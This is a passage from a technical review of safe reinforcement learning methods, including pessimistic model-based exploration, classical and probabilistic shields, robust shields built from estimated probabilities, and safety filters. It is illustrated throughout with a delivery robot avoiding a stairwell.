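SOOPER's theorem also requires the robot to be very cautious. The pessimistic estimate adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step. With γ = 0.99 and four state variables, an error bar of 1% of σ adds about 3 to the cost of each step, even if the error bars are multiplied by only 1. That is a hundred times the robot's whole budget, so a robot that followed the theorem would keep handing over to the safe policy at its first step for a very long time.

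The newest method, SBSRL (*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee et al., 2026), replaces the worst-case calculation with random sampling. It draws M models of the dynamics and allows only policies that stay below a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one model is probably very close to the true dynamics, and a policy that meets the reduced budget in that model is also safe in reality. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the policies are safe in every episode. To keep the agent learning, SBSRL also requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty.

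The number of models grows exponentially with the number of state variables and with B². With four variables, B = 2 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives at least 13,700 models, even if one of them only has to match the truth loosely. For the robot, the match would have to be within 0.6 nanometres if σ is one centimetre. The experiments used 30 models. Vignola and colleagues call their formula a conservative worst case and report that far fewer models are enough in practice.

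### What happened in training

These methods have their clearest results in small simulated tasks with Gaussian processes. ActSafe explored two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, for ten episodes each without incurring any safety cost. A version that used only the model's average prediction was unsafe. ActSafe ended with a lower reward than the unsafe methods.

Vignola and colleagues used the same two tasks to compare three ways of drawing the models. Two had no violations. The third had none on the pendulum and a few small ones on the cart, where the largest violation averaged 0.025 over five runs against a limit of 1.5. But the main experiments drew models in a faster way, which the theorem does not cover. They also used a fixed penalty for exceeding the budget instead of a strict constraint.

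Larger tasks require neural networks, which the methods' theorems do not cover. For these tasks, all three methods train several networks on the same data and use their disagreement as the error bar. But the networks can agree and still be wrong, for instance about a wet floor that is absent from their training data. Vignola and colleagues state that their network version "does not inherit the GP [Gaussian process] theorems".

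The network version of ActSafe learned from camera images in Safety Gym. It first collected data for 200,000 steps, equivalent to 400 of the delivery robot's 1,000 episodes, without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. After this warm-up, it had far fewer violations than other methods, including CPO, but still had some.

SOOPER was the only method in its comparison to keep its average cost within the limit throughout training in all five simulated tasks with altered dynamics. Each measurement averaged 128 trajectories, so individual trajectories may still have exceeded the limit. The network version of SBSRL, which used only five networks, also stayed within its limits in five simulated tasks, with 25 runs per task.

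Both groups also trained a small, real remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres to reach a goal. The controller acted 60 times a second. SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy over five runs, and its average cost stayed within the budget. SBSRL trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs and also stayed within its budget, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. The cost in the SBSRL experiment was the energy lost in collisions, and the budget allowed light contact with the tyres.

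These hardware results are the best evidence that the approach works outside a simulator, but they come from eight runs with a car that can hit a tyre without much harm. Eight runs would probably not reveal a 1% chance of a serious failure per run.

### Where the safe policy comes from

All these guarantees assume that somebody can supply a safe policy. This assumption may be less demanding than it seems, because a safe policy does not have to perform well. Li and colleagues give the example of a rule-based driving controller that puts avoiding collisions first and obeys strict speed limits. For the delivery robot, even standing still would count if it is harmless.

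Testing such a controller also takes fairly few trips. Completing 152 trips without a fall rules out a fall rate above 0.03 with 99% confidence. Even if the general-purpose rule of Li and colleagues were adjusted to use the fact that an episode's cost is at most 1, it would require about 87,500 trips without a fall in a run of 100,000.

The rule of Liu and colleagues instead requires too few trips. It would stop after about 244 trips without a fall, for a claimed 99% confidence that the fall rate is at most 0.01, but a policy with that fall rate has a 9% chance of completing 244 trips safely. Their formula shrinks the error as if each of a trip's 500 steps were a separate measurement of the fall rate, but each trip provides only one.

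However, testing a policy from the usual starting point does not show that it is safe from everywhere else. A controller tested only on the detour may fail to back the robot away from the stairwell. This matters for SOOPER because the safe policy takes over wherever the learning policy has led the robot. Wendl and colleagues therefore assume that, from every state, the safe policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best policy for the constrained problem.

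The starting policy can also limit what the agent eventually learns. The optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues covers only policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Suppose the robot knows a safe path to the left of the stairwell, but a better one runs to the right. Any gradual shift from one path to the other passes over the stairs, so the robot may never find the better path. Their theory uses policies that always choose the same action in the same state, so the robot can't avoid this problem by choosing randomly between the two paths.

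A starting policy can also come from recorded data. Wendl and colleagues trained one on 2 million recorded steps, as many as in 4,000 delivery trips. The race car in the SBSRL experiment needed only 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, collected by a safe but slow policy. In simulation, Vignola and colleagues allowed the policy that collected the data to be unsafe. A real robot could have accidents while collecting such data.

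Using a simulator avoids those accidents, but the theorems then require a known limit on how far the simulator differs from reality. The starting policy must be safe in every environment within that limit. If the real floor is more slippery than the limit allows, the guarantee does not apply, even in the first episode.

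## Shields that rest on a known model

Like a safe starting policy, a shield depends on what its designers know about the environment. It checks each action against a model of that environment and blocks or replaces any that could lead to harm. The agent needs neither a safe policy nor any data. If the model is right, a robot with random network weights is as safe on its first trip as a fully trained one.

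### How to compute a shield

The standard construction comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017). It starts from a safety rule, such as "never enter the stairwell", and a simplified model called an abstraction. The abstraction lists what can happen after each action, without probabilities. It can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as which parcel goes to which office, but it must be conservative, meaning that it includes everything the real environment can do.

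The rule and the abstraction define a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks actions, the environment picks from the outcomes the abstraction lists, and the agent loses if it ever breaks the rule. Because the environment plays as an opponent, a winning strategy keeps the agent safe whichever of those outcomes occur.

A computer can solve the game by working backwards from the accidents:

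1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action has at least one outcome in a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the winning region, where the agent can stay safe forever. The shield allows an action only if all its outcomes lie in this region, and every state in the region has at least one such action. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, the computing time grows linearly with the size of the model. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but real applications may need far larger ones.

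### A corridor with a wet floor

Suppose the delivery robot is in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with the stairs at cell 5. It can move forward, move back or stay put. On a dry floor, "forward" moves it exactly one cell. Step 1 marks cell 5, and step 2 marks no others, because the robot can stay put in every other cell. The shield therefore allows "forward" at cell 3 and blocks it at cell 4.

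On a wet floor, "forward" may move the robot one cell or two, while the other actions work as before. The winning region is still cells 0 to 4. But "forward" at cell 3 can now end at the stairs, so the shield has to block it there too. It is still safe at cell 2, since the robot ends up in cell 3 or 4 and can stop.

If cell 4 sloped so steeply that the robot might roll down the stairs whatever it did, step 2 would mark cell 4 as well. The shield would then have to block "forward" at cell 3 on a dry floor, and at cells 2 and 3 on a wet one. A rule that forbade only the last step onto the stairs would act too late.

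Suppose the designers computed the shield from the dry model, and somebody then mops the corridor. At cell 3, the shield still allows "forward", as designed. If the robot makes this move once per episode and slips two cells 10% of the time, it falls about 100 times in 1,000 episodes, more than three times as often as a budget of 0.03 allows.

The original construction may even remove the remaining protection. Suppose the robot slips from cell 2 to cell 4, which the dry model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count this as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. A shield built in exactly this way then allows every action, including "forward" at cell 4. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends a fallback, such as braking or landing, for agents that leave the winning region, and the same precaution would make sense here.

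If the designers used the wet model every day, the robot would miss some deliveries. On a dry floor, a robot with the wet-floor shield can never get from cell 3 to cell 4, so it cannot serve an office beside cell 4 that it could have reached safely.

### What the guarantee covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule in any environment the abstraction covers, whatever it tries. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation no matter what the agent did next.

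For an agent that starts in the winning region, this guarantee is stronger than any that a budget can give. The agent has no accidents from the first step onwards, with zero probability of failure, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The only uncertainty is whether the model is correct. According to the overview, a shield can keep a robot out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the robot's vision system classifies an object correctly.

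Safety rules can also involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When its valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second may flow out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres might flow in before the valve can close again.

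### Lists and corrections

A preemptive shield limits the agent to a list of allowed actions. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. Both keep the agent equally safe, but they affect learning differently. Under a preemptive shield, the robot never tries "forward" at cell 3 on a wet floor. Under a post-posed shield, the robot chooses "forward" and the shield makes it stay, so the learning algorithm needs a rule for which action to credit with the result.

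Alshiekh and colleagues suggest two ways of handling an action that the shield rejects and replaces. The algorithm can punish the rejected action, which teaches the agent to avoid it, or give it the reward that the replacement earned, in which case the agent may keep choosing it forever. The agent can also rank several actions so that the shield can use the highest-ranked safe one.

In experiments, a simulated car without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training. With a shield, it learned faster and never crashed. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine must surface and when it may not. The agent never broke either rule and performed as well as it did without a shield. However, the shield read the oxygen level and other inputs directly from the game's simulator, while the agent saw only the screen.

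### How small risks add up

A classical shield is too strict where every useful action carries some risk. If a gust of wind has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing a drone into a wall, the shield handles that crash the same way as a likely one. Researchers have therefore developed shields that tolerate some risk, but these need a model that includes the probability of each outcome.

The common version is the δ-shield. For each action, it calculates the lowest probability of failure the agent can still achieve after taking it. It blocks the action if this probability is too far above the lowest achievable in the current state, measured as a ratio or a difference. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) make these calculations while the agent is on its way to its next decision, and look only a fixed number of steps ahead. They warn that the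 agent may reach a state where every available action is dangerous. For example, if a robot rolling towards stairs needs ten steps to stop, a shield that looks five steps ahead will detect the stairs too late.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that δ-shields do not guarantee any bound on the total probability of failure. The shield evaluates each action as if the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, and repeats this assumption at the next action.

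Suppose the delivery robot passes ten junctions on each trip, and at each one it can take a safe detour or a shortcut with a 1% chance of a fall. A δ-shield that permits each action to increase the probability of a fall by up to 0.01 allows all ten shortcuts, and a robot that takes them all falls on 9.6% of its trips. A stricter δ-shield blocks all ten. The robot could take three shortcuts and stay within its budget of 0.03, but no fixed threshold per action produces this result. The version that uses a ratio also blocks every shortcut, because the lowest achievable probability of a fall is zero and any positive risk exceeds every multiple of zero.

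*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that risk can add up in this way, but favours judging each action separately because methods that track past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

Heck and colleagues define two properties of an ideal shield. It is safe, meaning that every policy has a total failure probability within the limit once the shield is in place. It is also maximally permissive, meaning that it never changes the actions of a policy that is already within the limit. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For any limit between 0 and 1, they prove that there is a five-state environment where no shield can have both.

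The proof is short, and it works with the robot's budget of 0.03. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or the second floor with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a shortcut on which the robot falls 6% of the time. (In the original example, the dangerous action always fails and the limit is 0.5.)

| Policy | Probability of a fall per trip |
|---|---|
| Shortcut on the first floor only | 0.03 |
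| Shortcut on the second floor only | 0.03 |
| Shortcut on both floors | 0.06 |

The shield observes the trip so far and the robot's proposed action, but not the rest of the policy. Suppose a robot that takes shortcuts on both floors arrives on the first floor.

- If the shield blocks the shortcut, it must also block it for a robot that takes shortcuts only on the first floor, because the two robots have behaved identically so far. That robot was within the limit, so the shield is not maximally permissive.
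- If the shield allows the shortcut, it has to intervene when the same robot arrives on the second floor, or the total risk will be 0.06. But it must then also intervene against a robot that takes shortcuts only on the second floor, which was within the limit too.

The shield would need information about what the robot would have done on the floor it did not visit, and more memory or computing power would not provide it.

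### What a shield can do instead

Heck and colleagues propose several shields that give up part of this ideal. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not visit. It adds up the extra risks the agent takes, weighting each by the probability of reaching that point. In the lift example, a shortcut on either floor adds 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03, so the shield allows both, and a robot that uses both exceeds the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the unvisited branches, so it is safe but blocks both shortcuts.

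A saturated shield is safe, but allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe. In the lift example, it might allow the shortcut on only one floor, or on both floors but only half the time. Heck and colleagues prove that such a shield always exists, but their proof does not give a way to compute one.

The practical method approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts by allowing only the safest actions, then works through a record of the agent's past choices. It adds a choice to the allowed set only if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit is still within the limit. The final set depends on the order in which choices come up. If the first-floor shortcut comes up first, the shield accepts it and later rejects the one on the second floor.

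An online version needs no record in advance. It learns which choices to allow from what the agent proposes during training, and it keeps every episode within the limit. The shield must be updated only between episodes. If it changed during a trip, it would allow whichever shortcut the robot came across, and the total risk would again be 0.06.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on agents trained only for reward. Each shield's column in the table lists the probability of failure, followed by the share of actions the shield allowed. The δ-shield is the version based on a difference.

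| Task | Failure without a shield | Limit | Classical | δ-shield | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid with a pit | 12.5% | 10% | 0%, 2% | 0%, 2% | 10%, 20% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 1% | 0%, 77% | 47.9%, 100% | 1%, 79% |
| Small drone map | 24.0% | 20% | 0%, 21% | 24.0%, 100% | 16%, 54% |
| Large drone map | 91.2% | 20% | 0%, 16% | 13.9%, 92% | 20%, 73% |

In the first three tasks, the δ-shield either was as strict as the classical shield or had no effect. In power management, the agent's battery ran out 48 times as often as the limit allowed. On the large drone map, the δ-shield stayed within the limit and allowed more actions than the online shield, but nothing guaranteed this result in advance. The online shield made at least 700 decisions per second in all four tasks.

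Heck and colleagues assume that the designer of these shields knows the exact probability of every outcome, whereas a classical shield requires only a complete list of possible outcomes. If the designer assumed that robots fall on 6% of shortcuts but they actually fell on 12%, a shield computed for a risk limit of 0.03 would permit a risk of 0.06.

### A risk allowance that the agent divides up

The impossibility result assumes that the shield has no information about the agent's plans for other branches. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, have the agent commit to those plans in advance. As in the related method ProSh, it carries a risk allowance, which here starts at the limit p. With each action, it also chooses the allowance it will have in each state that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

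- The average of the next allowances, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current allowance.
- The allowance in a state may not be lower than the smallest probability of failure achievable from that state.

In the lift, a robot with an average allowance of 0.03 has to divide it between the two floors before the doors open. It can assign 0.06 to the first floor and nothing to the second, or the reverse. It can also assign 0.03 to each, which lets it take the shortcut half the time on either floor. Taking the shortcut every time on both floors would require 0.06 on each, which would raise the average to 0.06 and exceed the allowance.

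These conditions limit the total risk. In a state where the robot has fallen, the probability of failure is 1, so the allowance there has to be 1. The average allowance starts at p and never rises, so the robot can reach such states with a probability of at most p. This bound holds for every policy the agent tries during learning, including an untrained one. The bound applies to the undiscounted probability of ever failing, so late falls count as much as early ones. The best policy under the shield is also the best policy within the limit, provided the smallest achievable probabilities of failure are known exactly.

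ProSh has to learn these probabilities with a critic. Here the designers know the safety dynamics (the part of the environment's behaviour that affects safety), so they can calculate the probabilities beforehand. The usual algorithm approaches the true values from below, which would make the environment look safer than it is. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use an algorithm that gives an upper bound.

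Their agents stayed within the limit throughout training in all six simulated tasks and earned more reward than agents trained with CPO or a Lagrange multiplier. In one task, based on Pac-Man, the safety model left out the coins but still had more than 100,000 states. In two tasks, the agent had to cross or go around a field of lava with at most a 1% risk per episode. It learned much more slowly in these tasks than an unshielded agent, which headed straight for the goal. Training lasted 200,000 steps, or at least 333 episodes of up to 600 steps, so a 1% limit still permits an average of about three falls into the lava.

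### Whether shielding costs reward

Slower learning does not necessarily lead to a worse policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a perfect safety filter loses no reward that a safe agent could have earned. A safety filter does the same job as a post-posed shield, but works directly on the original states, which are often continuous, instead of on a finite abstraction. A perfect filter replaces an action only if it could take the agent out of the largest region where the agent can stay safe forever.

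A perfect filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so every safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. Any other policy becomes safe once its actions pass through the filter. The best reward with the filter is therefore the best reward that any safe policy can earn. A learning algorithm that would find the best policy in an ordinary environment will also find the best policy with the filter in place, without any information about the filter.

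The theorem assumes that training episodes always start in the safe region, that the environment does not change over time, and that the filter fits the real environment exactly. A wet-floor shield is not a perfect filter in a dry corridor, because it blocks deliveries beside cell 4 that the robot could make safely. The theorem does not address how fast the agent learns.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium. In one task the car drove to a goal between pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. Computing a filter exactly becomes impractical beyond six state variables, and the car provides more than 40 measurements. The researchers therefore trained a fallback policy to keep the car safe and built two filters around it. One used a learned estimate of how safe each action was. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the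 fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could still stop.

With the simulation-based filter, the car had no violations in five training runs per task. With the learned filter, it had some, but fewer than with CPO or with an unfiltered agent. Both filtered agents matched or exceeded the final reward of the CPO and unfiltered agents. In the circling task, the agent with the simulation-based filter learned fastest, probably because it spent no time on attempts that would have hit the wall.

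This supports the theorem, though under favourable conditions. The environment was a simulation, so the filter could predict the results of an action almost perfectly. The violation count also covers only the training of the driving policy, not any crashes while the fallback policy was learning.

### When corrections hide the right direction

The theorem describes the best policy, but an agent may have trouble finding that policy. Many filters replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Suppose the robot may drive at up to 1 metre per second near the stairs, and the best speed there is 0.6. If it chooses either 5 or 2 metres per second, the filter reduces its speed to 1. Both choices earn the same reward, so the agent gets no sign that 2 was closer to the best speed.

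In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this effect action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with such a filter. If the filter counts as part of the environment, the critic learns the same value for every unsafe speed. An exact critic therefore provides no direction for improvement, although errors in a learned critic can happen to provide one. If the filter counts as part of the policy, the algorithm calculates how the corrected action changes when the chosen action changes. For chosen speeds above 1, the corrected action stays the same, so the update is zero however good the critic is.

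Their experiments covered four tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a four-rotor drone, steering around obstacles, and managing a building's energy use. With an algorithm that always chooses the same action in a given state, treating the filter as part of the policy kept several runs from converging and gave clearly worse results in three tasks. With an algorithm that chooses at random, the two approaches produced identical updates.

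Penalizing each correction in proportion to the squared distance between the chosen and the safe action usually repaired the damage from action aliasing. The robot would then receive a smaller penalty at 2 metres per second than at 5, so it would learn to slow down. With a similar remedy, treating the filter as part of the policy worked as well as the alternative or better, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. Too large a penalty made the pendulum agent perform much worse. In a grid task run by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent found the best path only when it ranked three actions at a time and received no penalty. In these experiments, action aliasing affected how well the agent learned, but the filter kept its actions safe.

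An agent that trains behind a shield may also never learn to be safe without it. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which the agents had to avoid collisions. The shield improved performance during training in every experiment, but when the researchers removed it, most of the resulting policies were less safe than those of agents trained without one. This happened even when agents received a negative reward for each blocked action. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training, and its model has to remain correct for as long as the robot works in the building.

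## Shields built from a learned or uncertain model

A shield that uses probabilities is only as reliable as the probabilities in its model. Some of these, such as how often a robot slips on a wet floor, are usually unknown and must be estimated from trials. An estimate that is too low makes the shield too permissive. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) therefore build a shield from ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit in the real environment.

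### One slippery step

In the six-cell corridor from earlier, the stairs are at cell 5. Once per trip, the delivery robot at cell 3 can either move forward to serve the office beside cell 4 or stay put, which is safe. If it slips while moving, it slides two cells and falls. Its budget is 0.03 falls per trip. In 100 trials of the forward move, it slipped twice.

The natural estimate of the slip probability is 2/100 = 0.02. A shield that uses this estimate allows the move on every trip. But a floor with a slip probability of 0.05 produces two or fewer slips in 100 trials about 12% of the time. On that floor, the robot would fall about 50 times in 1,000 episodes, exceeding its budget of 30.

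Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson method, which finds the probabilities that are compatible with the data. The 99% upper limit is the slip probability u at which two or fewer slips in 100 trials would have only a 1% chance:

(1 − u)¹⁰⁰ + 100u(1 − u)⁹⁹ + 4,950u²(1 − u)⁹⁸ = 0.01.

The solution is u = 0.081, an upper limit on the probability of a slip that is over the budget of 0.03. A shield that can only allow or block the move therefore has to block it. A shield that can limit how often the robot makes the move allows it on 0.03/0.081, or 37%, of trips. If the robot slips 200 times in 10,000 trials, the estimated probability is still 0.02, but the upper limit drops to 0.0235, so both kinds of shield allow the move every time.

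The method used to compute the upper limit matters when accidents are rare. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity. It gives 99% upper limits of 0.17 after 100 trials and 0.035 after 10,000, so the move would still be over budget. These limits are looser because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for the lower variance of rare-event counts.

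### Safety under the worst probabilities

The intervals for all the transitions together define a robust MDP, the set of environments whose probabilities fit the data. An agent still carries a risk allowance from step to step and divides it among the states that might come next. The robust shield extends this rule by requiring the average of the next allowances to stay within the current one for every set of probabilities in the intervals. At cell 3, a fall requires an allowance of 1 and cell 4 requires none, so moving forward requires an average allowance of 0.081 in the worst case. With an allowance of 0.03, the robot can move forward on 37% of trips, as before.

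Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this shield is sound, meaning that every policy that follows it is within the limit for every environment in the set. They also prove that, for every policy that is safe throughout the set, the shield permits one that earns as much reward, provided the worst-case risks are computed exactly. If the computation overestimates the risks slightly, the agent may lose a little reward. The shield can also use a simplified model, but the result about reward then requires that each history in the simplified model correspond to only one real history.

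The agent commits to its plans for every branch when it divides its allowance, so Heck and colleagues' proof that no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive does not apply here.

### From one interval to the whole model

The shield's guarantee assumes that every interval contains the true probability of its transition. If each interval misses with probability at most τ and the model has ψ transitions, then by the union bound all the intervals are correct with confidence at least 1 − ψτ, and the shield's guarantee holds with the same confidence.

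One of the test environments is a grid of 225 cells with five actions. If nobody knows which cells each action can lead to, there are 225² × 5, or about 253,000, possible transitions. An overall confidence of 95% leaves τ = 0.0000002 for each interval. The table shows the effect on the slippery step if the corridor were part of a model of that size, using the paper's formula, which splits τ between the two ends of the interval.

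| Trials | Slips | 99% limit for this step alone | Permitted trips | Limit for 95% confidence in the whole model | Permitted trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.081 | 37% | 0.20 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.033 | 91% | 0.053 | 56% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.0235 | 100% | 0.028 | 100% |

Covering the whole model has a substantial downside with 100 trials but makes little difference with 10,000. Because the agent keeps the same shield throughout training, the 95% guarantee applies to the entire run, however many updates the agent makes.

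The other 5% of cases could raise the average number of falls over 1,000 episodes by nearly 50, which is more than the entire budget. Raising the confidence to 99.9% would reduce this increase to about one fall and require roughly a quarter more data.

### Who keeps the robot safe while it collects data

The guarantee begins only once the shield exists, and building the shield requires data about dangerous moves. If the robot practised the slippery step on the real stairs, 10,000 trials would cause about 200 falls. It could practise in a corridor without stairs, but somebody would then have to know that both floors are equally slippery.

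Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the data come from earlier operation or a simulator. Their experiments use a simulator that can try every action in every state, so any accidents this causes happen in simulation. But the intervals then describe the simulated floor. If the real floor is more slippery, more samples from the simulator will not reveal the difference.

Galesloot and colleagues train the agent only on a fixed set of records from an existing policy, called the baseline, so any accidents during data collection happen under the baseline. If a cautious baseline never moved forward from cell 3, the interval for the probability of a slip runs from almost 0 to 1, and the shield blocks the move. Their shield also doesn't account for risks the agent has already taken, so small risks can add up as they do under a δ-shield.

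An agent could also collect the data gradually, as in pessimistic exploration from a known safe policy. But the permitted error would then have to be divided among all the recomputations of the shield, and the robust-shielding theorem covers only a single computation.

### What the robust shield achieved in simulation

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of three tasks: keeping a media player's buffer filled, crossing a grid with bombs, and collecting coins in a game like Pac-Man. They compared their shield with one built from the true probabilities and one that treated simple estimates as exact. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. At 20,000, the 225-cell grid would need 22.5 million samples, 45 times the number of steps in the delivery robot's training run.

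The robust shield kept the measured safety rate above the required level in all six tasks. With few samples, it led to much lower reward, and in a slippery version of the Pac-Man game it could not be built because no policy met the limit under the worst-case probabilities. With more samples, the reward came close to that achieved with the shield built from the true probabilities. The shield based on simple estimates often led to good rewards but frequently missed the required safety rate when samples were few.

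These results show the drawbacks of caution better than they test the guarantee. Four of the six tasks allowed violations in up to half of all episodes. The researchers measured each safety rate on 15 episodes and averaged over three runs. In the ordinary Pac-Man game, where the limit was 5%, a policy that violated the constraint in 10% of episodes would still have a 21% chance of completing 15 episodes without a violation.

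The paper also bounds the reward lost because the intervals are wide. Without discounting, the bound depends on how long an episode can take to settle into a safe or unsafe outcome. For the 225-cell grid, the paper's general formula puts this time at more than 10³⁶² steps. The theorem therefore shows that the loss eventually vanishes, but the evidence that 20,000 samples can be enough comes from the experiments.

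### Proofs with unknown quantities

Some shields protect the agent while it learns about its environment. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), an expert writes down how the system moves, using symbols for the unknown quantities and setting cautious initial bounds on them. The expert then proves, with computer assistance, that the controller is safe for every value within the bounds. As measurements arrive, the shield tightens the bounds and allows more actions.

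One example is a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track but whose braking strength is uncertain. A train braking at rate b from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2b). Suppose the train is travelling at 20 metres per second and the initial bound guarantees braking of only 0.5 m/s². The shield must then make it start braking at least 400 metres before the point. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8 m/s², 250 metres is enough.

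Each time the shield tightens its bounds, there is a small chance that the new bounds are wrong. The shield subtracts this chance from a total allowance set in advance, typically about one in a million. With that allowance, if each update may fail with probability 10⁻⁸, the shield can make 100 updates. After that, the bounds stay fixed, but the agent can keep learning within them. The shield must also choose how to weight measurements before reading their values, and it may not reuse a measurement later. Otherwise, the agent could select the readings that indicate the strongest brakes.

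Feng and colleagues prove that an entire run, including the early learning, is safe with probability at least one minus this total. The guarantee applies to the true environment if it behaves as the equations allow, the initial bounds are correct, and the measurement noise follows the assumed distribution. This is the strongest training-time guarantee among the learned shields described here, and it requires the most from the expert.

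### Recomputing the shield during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that collecting data first and shielding afterwards leaves the agent unprotected during collection. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. It estimates the probabilities as it learns and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes.

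However, 5% of its actions are random, and these bypass the shield. In cell 4, where the delivery robot has three actions to choose from, it would have a 1.7% chance per step of randomly moving onto the stairs. When the researchers made random actions obey the shield, the agent missed better routes in two of five tasks, because the shield also blocked safe moves that it had too little data about.

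Brorholt and colleagues do not prove a limit on violations during training. One of their three ways of estimating probabilities gives intervals with a stated confidence, but their default does not. The default still helped a great deal in some tasks. In one, where the agent collected rewards near a gravity well, the final policy was unsafe in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99% without a shield. In a task based on avoiding another aircraft, cautious estimates did not always lead to safer policies. The agent found a mediocre route early, and the shield kept it on that route because alternatives with less data looked more dangerous.

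### Looking ahead in a learned world

A robot with a camera has too many possible states for a table of transitions. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) instead uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures. It accepts the action if at least 99% of them are safe, and otherwise hands control to a backup policy trained to avoid violations. The world model predicts 15 steps ahead, and learned safety critics extend the check to 30 steps.

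Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a check made in the world model is also valid for the real environment, but their theorem assumes the model is accurate in every state. With the settings used in the experiments, its predicted probabilities for the next state may differ from the true ones by at most 0.003 (in total variation distance). Even then, the paper's formula gives only about 75% confidence in a check that uses 512 simulated futures. Nobody established that the network was this accurate in the Atari games used for testing, so the guarantee does not cover those games. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that there are few guarantees early in training, when the world model, the critics and the backup policy are all untrained.

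The table compares violations over 10 million steps for the same learning algorithm with and without the shield, in one run each.

| Game | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 |
| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% to 97%, but more than 10,000 remained in each. The best scores were about the same or higher.

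Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) also compute shields from a learned world model, for several agents at once, in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They describe the result as a formal guarantee with high probability. But they first train the model on random actions with no shield, so the guarantee cannot cover that phase. Afterwards, it depends on the model's accuracy.

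### What the intervals leave out

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but not for a danger missing from the model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that no number of trials can prove a transition impossible, since it may be very rare. They therefore assume either that the possible transitions are known or that each has at least some minimum probability. If an action has always led to the same cell in the 225-cell grid, ruling out a second outcome takes about 1,600 trials when the minimum is 1%, and about 161,000 when it is 0.01%. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) also warns that a shielded agent may break its safety rule if the real environment's transitions differ from the model's.

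The intervals are also valid only if the environment stays the same. If the building's managers wax the corridor after 10,000 trials, the shield will still use an upper limit of 0.0235, however slippery the floor has become. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) deals with hidden quantities, such as friction, that vary between episodes. When its shield finds an acceptable action, the next state is safe with probability above 1 − δ. Otherwise, the shield takes the best action it has sampled, without that guarantee. The guarantee covers only one step, and with δ = 0.01 it gives no useful bound for a 500-step episode.

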